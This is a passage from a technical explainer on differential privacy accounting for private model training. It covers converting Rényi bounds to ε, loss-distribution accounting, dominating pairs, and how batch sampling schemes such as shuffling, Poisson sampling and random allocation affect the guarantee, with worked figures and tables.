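| Mironov's rule | 5.30 | 5.80 |
| Tangent rule | 4.73 | 5.43 |
| Exact privacy profile | 4.38 | – |

The tangent rule removes a little over 60 percent of the excess. For randomized response at δ = 1/4, the tangent rule lowers ε from 1.10 to 0.695, almost the exact value, at an order of about 3.

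### The best rule for one order

Step 1 of the derivation discards a term, so the line touches a slightly larger region than the true one. Balle and colleagues conjectured that tangents to the true boundary would give the optimal conversion. Their result about nested regions nearly proves this.

Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Three Variants of Differential Privacy*, settled the case of a single order by another route. They used a theorem about pairs of f-divergences: to find all the combinations of values that two such divergences can take, it is enough to look at distributions with two outcomes and then take mixtures of the results. The search for the worst mechanism thus shrinks to a search over one number p between δ and 1. The largest ρ that guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy at order α is

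ρ = ε + 1/(α − 1) · ln min [ p^α · (p − δ)^(1 − α) + (1 − p)^α · (e^ε − p + δ)^(1 − α) ],

where the minimum is over p. Substituting p = 1 − f and m = (p − δ)/e^ε shows that this is the tangent to the full boundary, with both terms kept.

The minimum has no simple formula, so Asoodeh and colleagues also derived explicit bounds. One is the 2020 rule, whose ε doesn't approach zero as ρ does, and another fixes this problem. With δ and ρ both equal to 10⁻⁴ at order 2, the 2020 rule gives ε = 7.82 and the other bound gives 0.41.

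They then compared their bounds with the older rule for repeated Gaussian noise with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their bounds lowered ε by as much as 0.75 over up to 1,000 releases and, for any ε above 6, allowed about 100 more releases. The 2020 rule alone accounts for essentially all of the gain, lowering ε from 8.84 to 8.08 after 1,000 releases.

### The best rule for all orders

A privacy accountant usually provides bounds at many orders, and each bound rules out a different set of pairs of error rates. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, therefore intersected the regions that the bounds allow. They also added orders between 0 and 1, for which the RDP inequality changes direction. Orders below 1/2 add nothing, because orders α and 1 − α constrain the same quantity with the datasets swapped, and the larger order gives the tighter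 limit.

The additional orders improve the bound slightly in the Gaussian example. For an attacker whose two error rates are equal, orders of 1 and above imply an error rate of at least 26.0 percent, and including orders down to 1/2 raises this bound to 26.5 percent. The true minimum is 30.9 percent.

Zhu and colleagues conjectured that no rule based on RDP alone could improve on the intersection at any point. Riess, Gomez and colleagues proved this in February 2026 in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*. They credit the 2020 paper with showing that orders below 1 are needed, but that paper defines RDP only for orders of 1 and above. It comes closest in an appendix on the Hellinger distance, which carries the same information as the Rényi divergence of order 1/2.

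The proof takes any point (f, m) on the lower edge of the intersection and constructs a mechanism that publishes a single bit. The bit is 1 with probability f on x and with probability 1 − m on x′. The mechanism has only two outputs, so none need to be merged, and its Rényi divergence at each order is exactly the quantity that the region for that order limits. The point lies in every region, so the mechanism satisfies every Rényi bound. An attacker who reads the bit has error rates f and m, so a rule that excluded this point would be wrong about this mechanism.

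These one-bit mechanisms are versions of randomized response, generally with different error rates for the two answers. Riess and colleagues also show that the intersection equals the true privacy region for ordinary randomized response. The intersection remains loose for Gaussian noise.

In the worked example, the optimal rule still gives ε = 4.73 to two decimal places, because the term that the 2020 derivation drops is about 1, compared with a total of roughly 169,000. Rényi bounds alone can't give a smaller ε, because another mechanism satisfies all the Gaussian mechanism's Rényi bounds, up to rounding, and has ε = 4.73 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This other mechanism publishes a 0 about once in 18,400 runs on x and once in 2.6 million runs on x′, and a 1 otherwise. An accountant can report 4.38 only if it also uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian.

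## Where the results enter the accounting of DP-SGD

Of the three papers, the 2020 one has most clearly influenced software. Google's accounting library, dp-accounting, uses exactly the tangent rule to convert Rényi bounds to an ε, as shown in *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021). The comments in the file credit two other 2020 papers, one by Canonne and colleagues and one by Asoodeh and colleagues, although Balle, Barthe and their co-authors had circulated the rule in 2019. Flower, a framework for training one model across many devices, also uses the formula through its *RdpAccountant*, a wrapper around Google's library.

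The programmers also added a special case for very small ρ, where the rule overstates ε. If 1 − e^(−ρ) is below δ², the code returns ε = 0. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this requires a total ρ below about 10⁻¹⁰, so the special case rarely matters in training.

The 2018 sampling theorem had a less direct influence because it bounds δ at a given ε, while RDP accounting uses the average of a power of the probability ratio. Accountants compute that average with formulas for Gaussian noise on a random batch. Abadi and colleagues began this work, and Mironov and co-authors extended it to fractional orders in 2019. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2019) bounds the RDP of any mechanism run on a random sample, provided the mechanism's RDP without sampling is known. Google's code uses a version of this bound for batches of fixed size.

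### One run through the accountant

In this example, DP-SGD runs for 1,000 steps with γ = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a noise multiplier σ of 1, so the noise's standard deviation equals the clipping threshold. The following calculation gives the privacy loss of one step.

1. Measure the noisy sum along the direction of Ann's gradient, in units of the clipping threshold, and subtract everyone else's contribution. Without Ann, the result follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With her in the dataset, the mean is 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise.
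2. At an output y, the ratio of the second density to the first is 1 − γ + γ·e^((2y − 1)/(2σ²)).
3. Raise this ratio to the power α, expand it with the binomial theorem, and average over y drawn without Ann. For a whole-number α the result is

A = Σ (α choose i) · γ^i · (1 − γ)^(α − i) · e^(i(i − 1)/(2σ²)), with i running from 0 to α.

4. The step costs ρ = ln A/(α − 1).

At order 8, A is 1.006275, which gives a Rényi privacy loss of 0.000894 for one step and 0.894 for the whole run. This converts to ε = 2.54 under Mironov's rule and ε = 2.11 under the tangent rule.

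With the tangent rule, orders 7 and 9 give 2.15 and 2.83. The figure jumps at order 9 because the rarest and most revealing outputs begin to dominate the average. Trying fractional orders as well can only lower the reported figure. By default, Opacus, Meta's library for private training, tries orders from 1.1 to 10.9 in steps of 0.1, then whole numbers from 12 to 63.

### Tracking the whole privacy loss

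The alternative to Rényi bounds is to keep the entire distribution of the privacy loss. If L is the total loss of a run on x, compared with x′, then

δ(ε) = the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)).

This is the hockey-stick divergence with P(y) factored out of each term P(y) − e^ε · Q(y). Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, also give the reverse formula: the density of the loss at t is δ″(t) − δ′(t). So for a given pair of distributions, the privacy profile and the loss distribution contain the same information. The loss distribution is more convenient because losses add up over the steps, whereas there is no simple rule for adding profiles.

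An accountant of this kind rounds the loss of one step to a fine grid and computes the distribution of the total loss with the fast Fourier transform, which quickly combines many independent distributions. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded values to keep their mean correct. The rounding errors then largely cancel, so for T identical steps the grid spacing can be about 1/√T instead of 1/T. The method gives nearly equal upper and lower bounds on ε.

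RDP accounting is looser, since mechanisms with a larger ε can satisfy the same Rényi bounds. The size of the gap is visible in a variant of the worked run. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, calculated the smallest noise multiplier that reaches a given ε under Poisson sampling with this kind of accounting. For 1,000 steps at γ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they found that σ = 1.22 is enough for ε = 1.26. Applying the formula for A to σ = 1.22 gives the other two rows:

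| Accounting method, σ = 1.22 | ε |
|---|---|
| RDP with Mironov's rule (order 12) | 1.72 |
| RDP with the tangent rule (order 12) | 1.41 |
| Whole loss distribution | 1.26 |

The 2020 rule thus removes about two thirds of the excess. The same gap appears in the 10,000-step run for which Abadi and colleagues reported ε ≈ 1.26 with σ = 4. According to Dong and Özgür, σ = 3.12 would have been enough, 22 percent less noise. *Privacy Accountant*, part of Google's dp-accounting documentation, describes loss-distribution accounting as generally tight but sometimes slow, and RDP accounting as faster but not tight in general.

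### The pair of distributions has to dominate

A privacy accountant can't check every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it needs one pair of distributions that gives a bound for all of them. Zhu and colleagues introduced dominating pairs for this purpose. P and Q dominate a mechanism if, for every ε, including negative values, H_ε(P‖Q) is at least as large as the same divergence between the mechanism's output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets. When each step has a dominating pair, the products of these distributions dominate the whole run, even if each step depends on earlier outputs.

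For one step of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, P is the mixture (1 − γ)·N(0, σ²) + γ·N(1, σ²), where N(m, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², and Q is N(0, σ²). Subtracting (1 + γ(e^ε − 1))·Q from P leaves γ·(N(1, σ²) − e^ε · N(0, σ²)), so the profile of the pair equals the bound from the 2018 theorem applied to Gaussian noise. The accountant composes this pair in both directions, for Ann's presence and for her absence, and then takes the larger δ.

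The condition "at every ε" matters because the δ of a two-step run at ε = 3 depends on the single-step profile at many other values. For example, a total loss of 3 can come from a step with loss 4 followed by one with loss −1. Lebeda and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that a pair of datasets that is worst for one step at the target ε is also worst for the whole run. They also showed that drawing a fresh batch of fixed size at each step can give a much weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling, as Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD*. This difference is easy to miss because the 2018 bounds for one step of the two schemes look almost the same.

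### What to report once the whole curve is available

Gomez, Kulynych, Balle and colleagues argue in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* (2025) that privacy accountants now compute far more than practitioners publish. They propose computing the full privacy profile, converting it to a trade-off curve, and reporting the smallest μ for which the mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy. Here μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the means of the two normal distributions that define the guarantee.

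At ε = 8, the privacy region allows an attacker with a 5 percent false alarm rate to detect Ann almost always. A Gaussian mechanism with the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ ≈ 1.67, so that attacker can detect her at most about 51 percent of the time.

A single μ can misrepresent a mechanism whose curve has a different shape. Gomez and colleagues therefore measure how far the true curve must shift to meet the Gaussian one, and advise publishing the full curve when the shift exceeds 0.01 and the difference matters. The fit was very close for large-scale private image classification and for the algorithm that protects the US census. Their μ is a safe bound, unlike older estimates based on the central limit theorem, which Gopi and colleagues found could significantly understate ε.

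### Shuffled data with Poisson accounting

All these calculations assume that the batches are Poisson samples. Most implementations shuffle the data instead, as Abadi and colleagues did, because batches of varying size are awkward for hardware and software. Opacus is an exception, since it supports Poisson sampling.

Chua and colleagues measured what the mismatch can cost in a single pass over the data with 10,000 steps and σ = 0.4. At ε = 4 they obtained:

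| How the batches are formed | δ at ε = 4 |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | at most 0.0000118 |
| Shuffling | at least 0.226 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | about 0.244 |

A developer who shuffled the data but reported the δ for Poisson subsampling would understate δ by a factor of at least 19,000. Even at ε = 12, shuffling has a δ of at least 7.5 · 10⁻⁵.

Their lower bound comes from a simple attack. Suppose every other record contributes −1 to its batch and Ann contributes +1. The shuffled batches all have the same size, so the sum of Ann's batch is 2 higher than the rest. If a blank record replaces hers, the difference is 1. The attacker only has to look at the highest sum, because the other records make Ann's batch identifiable. With Poisson sampling, the other records carry no information about which batch she is in. This dataset is extreme, and σ = 0.4 is little noise, but a differential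 privacy guarantee has to cover such datasets.

One remedy is to sample properly and then cap the batch size. Batches above the cap lose random examples, and smaller ones get dummy examples with zero weight. This increases δ by at most T(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds the cap, and a moderately higher cap makes that increase negligible. Google Research used this approach for VaultGemma and states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose text fills many sequences has weaker protection.

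The other remedy is to put each example in one batch chosen at random, independently of the rest. Chua and colleagues call this balls-and-bins sampling. It is almost as easy to implement as shuffling, and they proved which pair of distributions dominates it. In tests on two advertising datasets with 46 million and 16 million examples, shuffling, Poisson sampling and balls-and-bins produced similarly accurate models at noise levels common in practice. The estimated δ for balls-and-bins was similar to or lower than the δ for Poisson sampling.

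### Random allocation and the best sampling scheme

Random allocation extends balls-and-bins to several passes by placing each example in exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) shows when the Poisson formulas with γ = k/T are valid for this scheme.

It is valid for Rényi bounds at whole-number orders from 2 upwards, in the direction that compares outputs with Ann to outputs without her. To see why, draw α independent schedules for Ann and let N_t be the number of schedules that include step t. The average behind the Rényi divergence equals

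the average of exp( Σ N_t(N_t − 1)/(2σ²) ), with the sum over all steps t.

Under Poisson sampling, the steps are independent, so the average factors into one copy of A from the worked run for each step. Under random allocation, a schedule that includes one step can include fewer of the others. This negative dependence can only lower the average.

The same substitution fails for accounting by loss distribution. A Poisson schedule leaves Ann out of every batch with probability (1 − γ)^T, so her presence can't reduce an output's probability to less than (1 − γ)^T times its value without her. Random allocation always includes her, so some outputs are stronger evidence of her absence than any output under Poisson sampling, and the Poisson pair doesn't dominate. Che and Xu also proved that for k = 1 the Rényi comparison reverses in long runs at every order below 3/2. An accountant has to use a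 slightly higher sampling rate or compute the profile of random allocation directly.

Dong and Özgür took the second route and argue that random allocation is the better scheme. They compared all schemes in which each example draws its own schedule independently and joins k steps on average. When σ is small, Ann's privacy loss is roughly the number of steps she joins divided by 2σ². Poisson sampling lets that number vary, so an unlucky draw causes a large loss. Random allocation removes this risk by fixing the number. They proved that random allocation is optimal in the limits of very little and very much noise, and they have numerical evidence for the range in between.

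Across more than 60 training configurations, random allocation needed up to 9.6 percent less noise than Poisson sampling. The largest reduction came in a run with 176 steps, k = 3 and ε = 8. σ falls only from 1.22 to 1.18 for the variant of the worked run, and stays at 3.12 for the longer run by Abadi and colleagues. The calculation uses random simulation and took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on 16 to 32 processor cores.

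van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, give a closed formula for a single pass. It needs σ to be at least √(3/ln T), or 0.57 for 10,000 steps. In one of their examples, with σ = 1 and about 1.14 million steps, the attacker's two error rates add up to at least 0.99, where blind guessing gives 1. That would still leave δ at 0.01, far above what practitioners accept.

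### When only the last model is released

Standard accounting assumes that an attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. Publishing only the final model reveals less, because later steps add noise that helps hide the data used in earlier ones. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) studies how much privacy such random post-processing adds.

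Their simplest results apply when the post-processing produces overlapping output distributions from any two inputs. Under the strongest of these conditions, the new ε is again ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)), where γ now measures how much the output can depend on the input. The proof reuses the 2018 method of splitting mixtures. Gaussian noise on unbounded parameters doesn't meet the condition, because two starting points far enough apart remain easy to distinguish.

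Barthe and his coauthors therefore used couplings to analyze noisy gradient descent. The algorithm passes through the data once, one record at a time, and adds Gaussian noise at each step. They compared two datasets that differ in one record, where the algorithm takes r more steps after using that record.

1. The differing record moves the parameters of the two runs at most a distance Δ apart. From then on, both runs apply the same updates, with fresh noise of standard deviation s on the parameters.
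2. If the loss function is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step never moves two points further apart.
3. The proof closes the gap in r equal parts. At each step it couples the runs so that the noise hides a shift of Δ/r, which costs α(Δ/r)²/(2s²) in Rényi divergence.
4. The r parts together cost αΔ²/(2rs²), which is 1/r of the cost of hiding the whole gap in one step.

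Feldman and colleagues had proved this 1/r rate in 2018. The coupling version also accounts for how much each step shrinks distances. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, each step shrinks distances by a factor κ below 1, and the bound becomes αΔ²κ^(r + 1)/(2rs²), an exponential improvement. With κ = 0.99 and 1,000 later steps, the bound is more than 20,000 times smaller than without the shrinking.

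The person whose record is processed last gets no such benefit, because no later steps hide it. Balle and colleagues point out that some extra steps on public data would solve this, and that the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. In 2022 Altschuler and Talwar showed that, for smooth convex losses on a bounded set of parameters, the privacy loss from repeated passes stops growing after a certain number of steps.

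Neural networks don't have convex losses, so a gradient step can push two nearby sets of parameters apart. This makes κ larger than 1, and the bound then grows with every later step until it is useless. Privacy accounting for deep networks therefore still includes the privacy loss from every noisy gradient, even when the developer deletes all the intermediate models.
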